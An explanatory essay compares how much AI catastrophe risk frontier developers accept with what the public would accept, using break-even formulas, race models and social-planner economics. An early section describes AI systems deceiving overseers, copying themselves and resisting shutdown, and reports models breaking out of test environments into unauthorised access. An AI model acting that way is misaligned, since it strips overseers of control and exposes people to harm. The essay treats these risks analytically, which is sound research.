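# How much AI catastrophe risk developers accept, and how much the public would

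## What the gap is and how it could be measured

A few companies train the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The best known of these frontier AI companies are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Several people who lead, staff or fund such companies have publicly put the chance that AI causes a catastrophe at 10 percent or more, and they have kept building it. Catastrophe here means human extinction or a comparably severe and permanent loss of human control. People in the field call a person's estimate of this probability their p(doom). Surveys suggest that much of the public would reject far smaller risks.

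AI developers may be willing to accept more risk than everyone else, but these facts alone do not establish it, because a p(doom) is a forecast and a survey answer about acceptable odds is a preference. Someone can give a high p(doom) without finding that risk acceptable.

### Why AI might cause a catastrophe, and who decides whether to build it

Researchers worry that people could use a capable AI to design a biological weapon or cripple critical infrastructure, or that an AI acting on its own could deceive its overseers, copy itself elsewhere and resist a shutdown. Many expect this loss of control to become more likely once AI systems do most AI research, because each generation could then help design a stronger one faster than people could check it. The end point would be superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks. Axios' *AI's extinction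 debate breaks containment* quotes Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) and joined the company's board in September 2026. Without more robust alignment, he expects that "we will permanently lose control" of superintelligence, and that most people could then die.

People disagree about how close any of this is. According to Computer Weekly's summary, the International AI Safety Report of February 2026 concluded that AI systems could not yet cause a loss of control and that the evidence did not show when they might. That summer, PBS reported, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. These break-outs fall far short of a model that nobody can stop, but they made the worry about losing control less hypothetical.

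AI companies mostly decide for themselves whether to build a model. In American aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration limits how often a catastrophic failure may happen, and manufacturers must meet that limit, but AI has no equivalent. The US government has begun to intervene, but two recent interventions concerned who could use finished models, not whether companies could train them. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic announced a government directive to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, and the Commerce Department ended the restriction on 30 June, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert. OpenAI limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request and received approval for a broad release in July, according to the think tank Center for American Progress.

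Legislation has not changed this much. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of bills up to June 2026 by the think tank CSIS, found that the strictest American state proposals failed while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. Senate negotiators wanted the federal government to be able to block unsafe models, but that was in a draft, as *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, again asked Congress to regulate companies like his own, but the reception outside Anthropic was chilly, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). For now, the choice belongs to the executives and directors of a few companies, the investors who fund the work and, less directly, the employees who could leave.

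### Estimate, tolerance and action

Arguments about people who develop or fund AI tend to confuse three things. A risk estimate is how likely someone thinks a catastrophe is. A risk tolerance is how high a chance of catastrophe someone would accept for a given benefit. The third is the act of going ahead, such as by training the model, taking the job or investing.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes the sequence in international risk management standards. An organisation first decides how much risk it would accept, then estimates how likely and how severe the harm is, compares the two, and only then decides about release. This order is a safeguard, because a company that sets its limit after seeing the estimate can always set it high enough to allow release.

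Two engineers at the same company might both put the chance of catastrophe from advanced AI at 10 percent and still disagree about whether to build it. Suppose each could decide for the whole world, with nobody able to interfere afterwards. The first would build it at any chance of catastrophe up to 20 percent, because she expects it to end most disease and poverty. The second would refuse at any chance above 0.1 percent, because he finds the world tolerable as it is and thinks nobody has the right to risk other people's children to improve it.

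Both of them may still stay in their jobs, since no such switch exists. The cautious engineer can only choose whether the company builds with him or without him. If he believes his safety work lowers the chance of catastrophe from 10 percent to 9.9 percent, staying is the cautious choice, even though 9.9 percent is 99 times the risk he would accept. Companies reason the same way. Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (2026) reports that Samuel Marks, who leads an oversight team at Anthropic, attributed the industry's persistence to commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. So when one Anthropic researcher resigned over the danger in September 2026, and a senior colleague publicly agreed with him but stayed, outsiders could not tell from those two acts which man tolerated more risk. The Next Web's *An Anthropic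 researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) describes the situation as a trap in which nobody believes they can stop alone.

This belief is also convenient for anyone who wants to build AI for other reasons, and every company can hold it at once. Ziosi and colleagues describe a related habit. Many AI developers judge a new model by its marginal risk, the danger it adds to a baseline, which may be a competitor's latest model. Each release can then look nearly harmless while the total danger grows, and nobody has to decide whether that total is tolerable.

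A high stated estimate of the risk is no better as a guide to how much risk a developer would tolerate. Amodei has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25 percent, and he keeps asking for rules, which suggests he is not content with those odds. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports a less flattering explanation from critics, who think Anthropic and OpenAI exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that suits the dominant firms. Its reporters also talked with dozens of insiders over several months and found them increasingly frightened. Whichever explanation is true, we can't infer from the 25 percent estimate what chance Amodei would accept if the choice were his alone. Nor can we infer the tolerance of developers who put the risk near zero, since they could go ahead even if they would accept very little risk.

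The estimates are uncertain personal judgements about an event with no precedent, and Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* warns that their definitions, conditions and time horizons differ. Wording alone can change the answers. Nolan cites a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers in which the typical respondent gave 5 percent for AI causing extinction or something similarly severe, but 10 percent on a narrower question about humanity losing control of advanced AI. Many specialists also give the subject little thought. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* draws on nearly 4,000 researchers, most of whom worried about everyday problems in the use of AI.

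### The break-even probability and the "Faust parameter"

Economists can work out how much risk a person should accept by calculating a break-even probability, the highest chance of catastrophe at which a bet is still worth taking for that person. The calculation is simple algebra and depends on how good the person's life would be without advanced AI, how good it would be if AI went well, and how bad a catastrophe would be. Someone who already has a good life and would gain only a little from AI should refuse the bet at a level of risk that someone whose life AI could greatly improve might rationally accept.

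Two people who agree about every technical question can therefore face quite different bets. If the technology succeeds, a founder may collect a private upside, such as money, status, fame, or control over what comes next, on top of the benefits everyone gets. A nurse in the same city gets only the shared benefits, such as new medicines and cheaper goods, and faces the same chance of dying. But a break-even probability reflects one person's stakes and does not settle what risk that person will accept. The founder may find the bet favourable and still refuse it because billions of people would share the loss without having agreed to the risk.

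In February 2023, Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist then working on safety at OpenAI, described a similar idea in *Should GPT exist?*. He defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest chance of existential catastrophe they would accept in exchange for all of us learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions, so far as they have answers. The name comes from the scholar of legend who trades his soul for knowledge. Aaronson confessed that his own parameter might be as high as 0.02, or 2 percent. His figure might well be different if the benefit were a cure for cancer or a personal fortune, so a stated risk tolerance means little unless the benefit is also stated.

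The responses show how easily people mix these numbers up. Some readers took the 0.02 to be Aaronson's estimate of the risk, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asked why he thought the danger was "merely" 2 percent. Another reader had objected within minutes that nobody could reasonably put the probability of AI doom below about 0.3, so a man with a tolerance of 0.02 ought to oppose the technology. That was a fair challenge because it accepted Aaronson's tolerance and disputed his estimate, which he had not yet given.

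Aaronson's follow-up post, *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, pointed out the confusion and supplied the missing number, a probability of about 2 percent that the race to build generative AI plays a central causal role in human extinction. This matches his Faust parameter, perhaps by coincidence, since he derives neither figure. He gave a similar or even higher probability to the same race playing a central role in saving humanity, and concluded that research should proceed "with extreme caution". His conclusion thus took into account the disasters AI might prevent, which the Faust parameter leaves out. Even without AI, he put the chance of an existential catastrophe this century well above 2 percent, from nuclear war, climate change or other causes. Anyone who compares a builder's odds with the public's needs to know whether each side is counting the disasters AI might prevent.

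### What would count as a gap

The gap exists if the people building advanced AI accept, for everyone, a chance of catastrophe that most people would refuse. A difference in forecasts doesn't count. If developers put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent and the public puts it at 5, they disagree about the facts, and better evidence might bring their estimates together. Risks that people take only with their own lives don't count either, such as a mountaineer accepting a one-in-ten chance of dying on a climb.

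The benefit must also be the same on both sides of the comparison. Axios asks readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and remarks that almost nobody would tolerate such a risk from a plane, a drug or a reactor. The analogy captures how the warnings sound to outsiders, but it is a weak measure of how much AI risk the public would accept, because an airline passenger gains only a journey and can take the train instead. AI might bring far greater benefits, which is a reason to tolerate more risk, but people can't opt out of its risks, which is a reason to tolerate less.

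Competition makes it harder to say how much risk developers accept. Suppose every executive would prefer a worldwide halt but none will stop alone. The public would then face a risk that most people refuse and that developers would also refuse if they could, so enforceable rules would give both groups what they want. If developers would continue even when a worldwide halt was possible, the same rules would have to override their preference. Developers and the public differ in how much risk they tolerate only in this second case, though the danger to everyone else may be the same in both.

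Acceptable risk is the level that a society, through its public or its regulators, is willing to permit. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), which proposes adapting methods from nuclear power and aviation, calls this society-wide level "risk tolerance" and says regulators should set it through democratically legitimate processes. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites a survey in which 51 to 78 percent of AI experts agreed that third parties should set such thresholds.

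The gap would be fairly easy to measure if companies published explicit limits on the risk they accept. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* gives the example of a 10 percent cap on the yearly chance that a language model helps someone damage critical infrastructure. No AI developer had stated such a limit when the framework was proposed. Companies mostly use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues object that these thresholds stand in for risk without expressing how likely or how severe the harm would be. A company's risk tolerance is then only implicit in its choice of safeguards, and outsiders can rarely work it out.

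### The kinds of evidence

Researchers therefore have to study the question indirectly. Theory, chiefly economic models, can show what odds it would be rational for a person with given stakes to accept, although real people may accept quite different ones. Public statements, which are always made with an audience in mind, can show what risk builders estimate and occasionally, as with Aaronson, what risk they would tolerate. Letters, diaries and other documents can show motives that their writers had less reason to make look good, but they survive for few people and seldom contain a probability. Experiments can show whether people take bigger risks when somebody else bears part of the loss, though only at stakes far below extinction.

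A company's conduct can show how much time or money it will give up for safety. But a company may accept a risk because it expects its rivals to go ahead anyway, so the most informative conduct would be a choice where it could not blame competition, such as its response to a binding agreement that covered it and all its rivals.

Surveys can measure what odds the public says it would accept, though the jump from 5 to 10 percent among the machine learning researchers shows how much such answers can depend on the question. Regulators' numerical limits can show what risks societies have settled on for aircraft, reactors and other hazards. They set those limits with the benefits of air travel and electricity in mind, so applying them to AI means deciding how much more, if anything, AI's benefits are worth.

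## The arithmetic of a builder's bet

An AI catastrophe would kill the founder of an AI company just as it would kill a nurse, but success would pay the founder far more. If both think only of themselves, the founder should therefore accept a higher risk of catastrophe than the nurse.

This argument holds even if founders are no more callous than other people. If everyone stood to gain the same amount from AI, a selfish founder would accept the same odds of catastrophe as any selfish member of the public, because each would be weighing their own life against the same gain. They accept different odds because their gains differ, or because the founder expects a rival to run the risk anyway.

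### The break-even formula

Let u0 be the value of the founder's life as it is and uS its value if AI succeeds, both in utility, the economist's measure of how good an outcome is for a person. Death counts as zero. A founder who goes ahead at a chance of catastrophe p gets uS with probability 1 − p and nothing otherwise, so the bet is worth (1 − p) × uS. Refusing it is worth u0. Setting the two equal and solving for p gives the break-even probability:

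```
p* = 1 − u0/uS
```

Only the ratio of the two values matters. Someone who accepts a 10 percent chance of death must expect success to make life at least 11 percent more valuable. For a 25 percent chance, they must expect it to make life at least a third more valuable, and for a 50 percent chance, at least twice as valuable.

The hard part is estimating how much extra money raises the value of a life. Economists start with how much money people want in return for accepting small risks of death. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) uses a common American figure of about $10 million for the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left, or $250,000 a year. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six times what a person consumes in it.

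The calculation also needs a curvature, meaning how quickly each extra dollar loses value to a person. With a curvature of 1, which economists call logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, however rich the person already is. With a curvature of 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and utility levels off. If c is a person's consumption as a multiple of today's American average, these are the curves that match the factor of six:

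```
curvature 1:   u = 6 + ln(c)
curvature 2:   u = 7 − 1/c
```

Both curves give a utility of 6 to someone with average consumption. If AI multiplies that person's consumption by a hundred, utility rises to 10.6 on the logarithmic curve, so the break-even probability of catastrophe is 1 − 6/10.6, or 43 percent. With curvature 2, utility rises only to 6.99, and the break-even probability is 14 percent.

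| What success brings | Break-even, curvature 1 | Break-even, curvature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average person's consumption doubles | 10% | 8% |
| Average person's consumption rises a hundredfold | 43% | 14% |
| Founder already at 100 times the average gains another hundredfold | 30% | 0.1% |

### What money can and cannot explain

The choice of utility curve changes the acceptable risk by a factor of at most about three for someone of average means, but by a factor of about two hundred for the rich founder. With curvature 2, utility can never exceed 7, and the founder is already at 6.99. Another hundredfold gain would raise his utility only to 6.9999, so he would accept very little risk of death for it.

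On that curve, builders would accept less risk than the public, which is the reverse of the actual gap. The nurse whose consumption doubles would accept a risk of 8 percent. The founder who stands to become vastly richer would accept about a fiftieth of that if he wanted only money. Jones argues more generally that rich people should be much less willing to gamble with their lives than people for whom an extra dollar still matters a lot.

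Much of the economics literature favours utility curvatures above 1, but that is a judgement about people in general, and founders may differ. In his lecture slides *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) asks, beside the large risk that logarithmic utility can justify, "Maybe entrepreneurs are not very risk averse?" He offers no evidence either way in the slides.

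Both curves have odd implications when applied to people this rich. Suppose the founder consumes $4 million a year. Logarithmic utility implies that he values a year of life at about $42 million, while curvature 2 implies $2.8 billion. A founder with the higher valuation would take extreme precautions against small dangers, and would probably never ski or ride in a helicopter. How a founder treats ordinary risks is therefore a weak clue to how he might see this one.

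If curvature is anywhere near 2, money alone cannot explain why someone already rich would accept a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. Success would have to add 11 percent to the value of the founder's life in some other way. Fame or control over the future might do that for some people, since neither has to lose value as quickly as additional wealth does. A much longer life might also do it. Any of these can be included in the formula, but the formula cannot show which of them a given founder cares about, and almost any risk is worth taking under it if the prize is large enough.

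Delay also raises the break-even risk. The calculation so far assumes that catastrophe would come at once, but AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) points out that in many scenarios it would come decades after the decisions that caused it. A founder with 40 years to live might enjoy success for 20 of them before the disaster. If he values later years as much as earlier ones, he loses only half of what the formula assumes, and his break-even risk doubles. Someone with curvature 2 who gains a hundredfold would accept a 28 percent risk instead of 14.

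### "Someone else will build it"

In the formula, a founder who refuses the bet keeps life as it is, but few people in the industry believe they have that option. Elon Musk has indicated that he takes part in the race because he thinks it would happen without him, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The paper, by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to superintelligence, describes the developers who worry about catastrophe as stuck in a collective action problem.

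Suppose a rival will build if the founder does not, with a chance of catastrophe q, and let uR be the value of the founder's life if the rival succeeds. Refusing is now worth (1 − q) × uR, and the break-even becomes:

```
p* = 1 − (1 − q) × uR/uS
```

If the rival's AI carries a 20 percent risk of catastrophe, and the founder values his own success twice as much as the rival's, he breaks even when his own AI carries a risk of 1 − 0.8/2, or 60 percent. By his own reckoning, he would be no worse off if he tripled the risk to everyone on Earth.

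The rival matters most to a founder who would otherwise be cautious. The rich founder with curvature 2 would accept a 0.1 percent risk if the choice were his alone. If he believes a rival will build at 20 percent and leave his consumption unchanged, he will accept 20.1 percent, nearly all of it because of that belief. If he thinks the rival has only an even chance of going ahead, the figure falls to about 10 percent. A guess about a competitor can therefore raise the risk he accepts by more than the prospect of any fortune would, and a founder who already wants to build has a motive to guess high.

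When the founder's AI is exactly as dangerous as the rival's, the danger doesn't affect his choice. He is equally likely to survive whoever builds it, so he prefers to win whether his chance of survival is 99 percent or 1 percent. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) derives a version of this result for two racers who choose when to deploy an AI as capable as a human at all cognitive tasks. A catastrophe would harm both equally, so the harm cancels out when each compares leading with following. In a "suicide region", both deploy even though the expected payoff, with the danger included, is negative. A worse catastrophe enlarges this region because it lowers the expected payoff of deploying without making either racer more willing to wait.

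Tan's proposed remedies follow from the algebra. A liability that falls only on the developer who deploys unsafely does not cancel out, and a duty to share the winnings makes coming second less bad. No court could enforce the liability after an extinction, so it would have to deter developers beforehand.

This arithmetic depends on the rival going ahead regardless. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) drops that assumption. In its model, two firms watch each other and can stop for good, which ends any further risk. When the danger is high relative to the profits from going on, each firm wants to stop if and only if the other does. With perfect information they do stop, though possibly later than a single firm would. Suppose instead that each firm learns of its rival's stop only after a delay and also doubts that the rival is rational. If trust is low enough, both continue until disaster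 strikes, which is certain to happen. With more trust, both can stop at once.

Some real executives talk like the firms in this model. Fudenberg and Koh open with an exchange at Davos in January 2026, where someone asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew all his competitors would pause too. "I think so," he said. Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. If both men meant it, their companies' conduct reflects a lack of trust more than an appetite for risk. But neither had to act on his answer, since nobody was offering such an agreement.

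Racing can also make the rival more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the common view that racing is the best choice whatever the other side does, partly because racing makes the other side more likely to race too. In the formula, q and the chance that the rival goes ahead then depend on what the founder does. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports some behavioural support for this. Participants in a simplified race responded to their opponent's earlier actions, and those who had fallen behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development. The stakes were trivial compared with extinction, but the pattern fits a race in which each side's recklessness encourages the other's.

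Not everyone thinks that builders reason this way. *Making Sense of the Death Race* is an article on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone. The article describes the cynical view that builders assume someone else will build it, so they might as well get rich before they die. It finds some truth in this, but warns that such explanations often oversimplify human psychology.

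### How the total risk climbs

One founder who reasons like this may match or exceed a rival's risk, but when every founder does, the risk can keep climbing. If each still values success twice as much when it is their own, and one company takes a 20 percent risk of catastrophe, its rival will accept up to 60 percent. The first company will then accept up to 80 percent rather than lose, and the rival up to 90. Each step halves the lowest chance of survival that a builder will accept.

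Nobody has to go to these limits, and a company has no reason to take more risk than it needs to win. Its AI might also be built alongside the rival's instead of replacing it. Suppose the founder's project adds its own danger to the rival's 20 percent and has an even chance of finishing first. He would then accept up to a 33 percent risk from his own project, which brings the combined risk to at most 47 percent instead of 60.

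In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) worked out how much safety teams in such a race might settle on. In their model, each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Enmity, e, is 0 when teams don't mind who wins, and 1 when a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

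Consider a team that doesn't know anyone's capability, including its own, and that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, because a successful rival leaves the team with 1 − e instead of 1. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster, but only in the 1/n of cases where the team wins. The race settles where the gain, s × e/μ, equals the cost, 1/n. Hence:

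```
safety:              s = μ/(e × n)
chance of disaster:  1 − μ/(e × n)
```

Once μ reaches e × n, teams take every precaution and the chance of disaster is zero. With μ at 1 and full enmity, the chance is 50 percent for two teams and 80 percent for five. Halving enmity lowers these to zero and 60 percent. Full enmity is equivalent to setting uR to zero in the founder's formula, which would make him accept any risk short of certainty. But the teams still take some precautions, because a team that would have won anyway only hurts itself by cutting them.

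Better information makes this race more dangerous. If each of two bitter rivals knows its own capability, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent, because a team that knows it is weak will take more risks to catch up. Armstrong and colleagues think everyone would be better off not knowing in this case. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, firms generally need to see each other to stop together. A company may be tempted to cut corners if it learns how strong its rival is, but it can be reassured by learning that the rival has stopped.

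*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models a competition in which the technology destroys all the players if it passes a hidden threshold, and the total risk depends only on the player who restrains it least. Any stricter player can loosen its restraints and improve its chance of winning without adding to the danger. All players therefore end up with equally loose restraints, however much their values differ, and how loose those restraints can stay depends only on the player who cares most about winning.

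Polborn illustrates the other extreme with Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, who recalled thinking that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to run any chance of ending mankind. He later accepted a chance of up to about three in a million. A player who held Compton's original view would want no extra risk for any prize. Against a rival willing to take more risk, he could not change the total risk, and if he cared even slightly about winning, he would take as much risk as the rival.

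In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong and colleagues find that more competitors usually make a disaster more likely, while Polborn finds that two rivals can be the worst case and that additional ones reduce recklessness. The findings differ because Armstrong's model assumes that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, so a team in a crowded field is unlikely to cause one through its own carelessness. In Polborn's model any team's AI can cause a disaster, so a team's carelessness always adds to the risk, and with many competitors a small cut in safety is less likely to decide the winner. Polborn's assumption seems the better fit for several companies running powerful models at once, and Armstrong's for a single decisive breakthrough.

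Even companies with good motives can run into a related problem. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine several agents who all want what is best for everyone, and any one of whom can launch a project alone. Each estimates the project's value with some random error. Suppose the project is harmful, with a true value of −1, and the errors have a standard deviation of 1. A single agent would launch it by mistake about 16 percent of the time. With four agents, the chance that at least one launches it is about 50 percent. The risk grows because the project goes ahead if even the most optimistic agent favors it, and the highest estimate tends to exceed the true value by more as the number of agents increases.

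They conclude that each agent should demand more than a positive estimate before acting. In one version of their model, the estimate must exceed 0.54 when there are two agents and 1 when there are four. When any one agent can veto a project, the problem is reversed, and good projects are blocked too often.

The curse probably applies to AI companies only in a weaker form. It assumes independent errors, but these companies hire from the same pool and read the same research, so they are likely to make the same mistakes. It is also weaker because few organisations can afford to train a frontier model. Still, a single company could expose everyone to the danger, either because it sincerely underestimates it or because it fully understands it and minds it less. Outsiders could not tell from the launch which was the reason.

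Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure how much of the danger comes from labs racing each other. He models the period between AI that can automate machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human experts in every field. In his model, three racing labs get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A shared limit on the computing power each lab uses for research would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the chance to about 4 percent. One lab that slowed down alone would achieve much less, because its rivals would slow down only partly.

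Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and tuned the model to reproduce the racing speed, so neither number is a result of the model. His split between two causes of the added risk is more informative. Each lab counts only its own share of the danger it adds, and each wants to win the prize. With the baseline numbers, the contest for the prize accounts for about 65 percent of the difference in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule, and labs' disregard for one another's losses accounts for the rest. If racing carries a 25 percent risk, the contest accounts for 44 percent.

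### Why extinction drops out of an investor's choice

A small investor in AI companies faces an easier calculation than a founder. If the world ends with probability p whatever she does, each portfolio is worth (1 − p) times its value if the world survives, because it is worth nothing otherwise. The factor 1 − p is the same for AI shares, government bonds and cash, so it cannot change which mix is best. An investor who would put half her savings into AI shares at p = 0 should still put half there at p = 50 percent. The rival argument applies here in its purest form, since somebody else will buy the shares if she doesn't.

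Analysts who advise investors seem to see it this way. In Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (2026), Naveen Sarma of the rating agency S&P answered "No" when asked whether he cared about the AI apocalypse. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence suggested that the danger might even help AI companies, because firms and governments would have to buy AI to defend themselves. Mark Malek, chief investment officer at Siebert, worried more about a costly failure like the faulty software update that wiped out much of CrowdStrike's market value. Investors do have reason to consider losses of that kind when choosing a portfolio, because they survive them and other assets keep their value.

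The argument predates current worries about AI. In March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, Peter Berezin of BCA Research put the chance of a civilisation-ending nuclear war within a year at 10 percent and advised clients to "stay bullish on stocks", since no asset could protect them from one. Buiter (2022) agreed that nobody can hedge an apocalypse, but objected that the advice is useless unless investors know which assets would rise if the war didn't happen. He suspected that markets were in a bubble of denial. Econlib (2017), an economics website, gives another reason why prices might not move. Stock prices are relative, and a disaster that destroys everything gives nobody a reason to prefer one asset over another. High valuations for AI companies are therefore poor evidence that investors think the risk of extinction is low.

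The risk of extinction doesn't affect the choice between assets, but it does affect some other financial decisions. Someone who expects to die soon has less reason to save in any asset. The argument also fails for an investor whose money changes p. If a company could not train its next model without one fund's billions, the fund's managers face the same bet as the founder, and they would need the rival argument to justify treating p as fixed.

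Even apart from extinction, the public has a self-interested reason for a lower break-even than investors, because many people cannot buy the best stakes in AI companies. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026), a paper that discloses that an AI generated it, models households that risk losing their share of the economy if AI displaces them. AI shares would compensate them, but they cannot buy founders' stakes or shares in private companies. If such households dislike risk enough, they would veto AI development even when it would make society as a whole better off.

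### When builders care about other people

The arithmetic so far assumes that founders care only about themselves, but most have families. If a founder's spouse and children would share both the fortune and the catastrophe, u0 and uS rise in the same proportion and the break-even does not change. Caring about friends and relatives who would not share the fortune lowers it. The rich founder with logarithmic utility had a break-even of 30 percent. If he values each of 20 people with average consumption as much as himself, and AI would double their consumption, his break-even falls to 12 percent.

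Strangers can matter even more, because there are about eight billion of them. Suppose the founder puts a small weight on each stranger's utility relative to his own and, for simplicity, that they all now consume as much as the average American. The break-even risk is still one minus the ratio of the total value without AI to the total value with it. The table shows the results for the same founder.

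| Weight on each stranger | If AI doubles strangers' consumption | If AI does nothing for strangers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 30% |
| One billionth | 15% | 7% |
| One hundred-millionth | 11% | 0.9% |
| One millionth | 10% | 0.01% |

With a weight of one billionth on strangers, this founder would let more than 1.7 billion of them die to save himself. Yet even this little concern makes him refuse a 20 percent risk that he would otherwise have taken. AI Impacts notes that people rarely give much of their wealth to those who need it more, which suggests that most of us put small weights on strangers, but hardly as small as one billionth.

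The same page gives an example in which concern for others is not enough to stop a risky deployment. Someone must decide whether to deploy the largest model yet, and thinks there is a 1 percent chance that it is the dangerous one. Calling off the project would badly damage her career. She cares a lot about humanity's future, but not ten times as much as about her career. She would have to value it a hundred times as much for a 1 percent risk to it to outweigh losing her career. Counting eight billion lives one by one, as the table does, easily reaches that ratio, but someone who thinks of "humanity" as a single cause competing with her job may never reach it.

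Caring about strangers can make a founder less cautious. As he gives them more weight, his break-even risk moves towards theirs. The founder with curvature 2 would accept a risk of only 0.1 percent if he considered only himself. If he puts a weight of one billionth on each stranger, and AI success would double their consumption, he would accept about 7 percent, because they have far more to gain from extra consumption than he does. A very rich founder who tolerates a large risk may therefore be thinking mainly of other people's gains. This calculation leaves out whether those people would agree to the bet. It also gives no weight to future generations, as on a person-affecting view.

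Concern for others also weakens the argument that a rival will build anyway, but doesn't remove it. If the rival will build at a 20 percent risk of catastrophe, the logarithmic founder who cares only about himself will accept a risk of up to 44 percent to win. If he also puts a weight of one billionth on each stranger, and strangers' consumption doubles whoever succeeds, his limit falls to 25 percent. With ten times that weight, it falls to 21 percent. An unselfish founder would therefore build only if he believed his own AI was about as safe as the rival's, or safer. But every company can believe this about its own AI, in which case all of them will build.

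Companies that counted the public's losses would find it easier to hold back together, though. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed pace. The danger begins once AI gets ahead of safety. The firms care only about their own profits, which a disaster would end for good. When the danger is low, racing is the only outcome. At intermediate levels, the firms may either race or keep to the pace of safety research. When the danger is high, racing forever is no longer a stable outcome, and both firms can keep to that pace. In the model, firms that also took account of the harm to everyone else would race under fewer conditions. Unlike Tan's racers, each firm can see the other slow down and respond, so a worse danger does restrain them. Restraint becomes harder if a company can hide its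 most capable models for a while, because it can build a larger lead before its rival notices.

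## Economic models of how much extinction risk a society should accept

The founder and the nurse each had their own break-even probability. To find one for a whole society, economists imagine a social planner, a benevolent decision-maker who adds up everyone's utility and chooses for all of them. The planner's choice is a benchmark for judging how far a builder's choice departs from the common interest.

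### How long to run a dangerous AI

The best-known model is in Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (*American Economic Review: Insights*, 2024). Each year an AI runs, it raises everyone's consumption by 10 percent and has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. A planner decides in advance how many years to run it. To keep the algebra simple, Jones assumes that all the growth and risk arrive at once. Consumption then stays at the higher level forever if people survive, or at its original level if the planner never runs the AI.

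Suppose the planner is considering one more year. The gain is g, the growth in consumption. The cost is δ, the yearly chance of extinction, times v(c), the value of a year of life as a multiple of what a person consumes in it. This gives a simple rule:

```
keep running while:   g > δ × v(c)
stop when:            v(c) = g/δ
```

The size of the population and the discount rate (how much less the planner values later years) multiply both sides equally, so they cancel.

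With 10 percent growth and a 1 percent risk, the planner stops the AI once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. For the average American, this ratio is now about six. It rises as people get richer, so the planner runs the AI until the ratio reaches ten. On the logarithmic curve, the ratio rises so slowly that consumption must first grow 55-fold. With a curvature of 2, the ratio rises almost in proportion to consumption, so consumption needs to grow by only 57 percent.

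| Curvature | Years of running the AI | Consumption afterwards | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, the planner never switches the AI on, whatever the curvature of utility, because g/δ is then 5 and a year of life is already worth more than that. Jones says that both yearly risks are "completely made up", so the forty years and the one-in-three chance illustrate the trade-off and are not recommendations.

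The rule can also lead the planner to accept more total risk from a safer AI, because a safer AI is worth running for longer. At a yearly risk of 0.5 percent, the logarithmic planner would run the AI for 140 years and accept a 50 percent chance of extinction. As the yearly risk shrinks towards zero, the total risk it accepts rises towards 63 percent. With a curvature of 2, the total never exceeds about 5.4 percent, however small the yearly risk.

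### Why infinite wealth may not justify much risk

The two curves diverge because utility has an upper bound whenever curvature is above 1. The curvature-2 curve, for example, never exceeds 7. When curvature is 1 or less, utility grows without limit as consumption grows.

Jones tests this with the extreme case of a "singularity" that immediately gives everyone infinite consumption. He uses a second model, in which the planner either adopts the AI permanently, with a one-time risk of extinction, or never adopts it. Without the AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year. The highest acceptable risk is one minus the ratio of total welfare without AI to total welfare with it, which has the same form as the founder's break-even formula.

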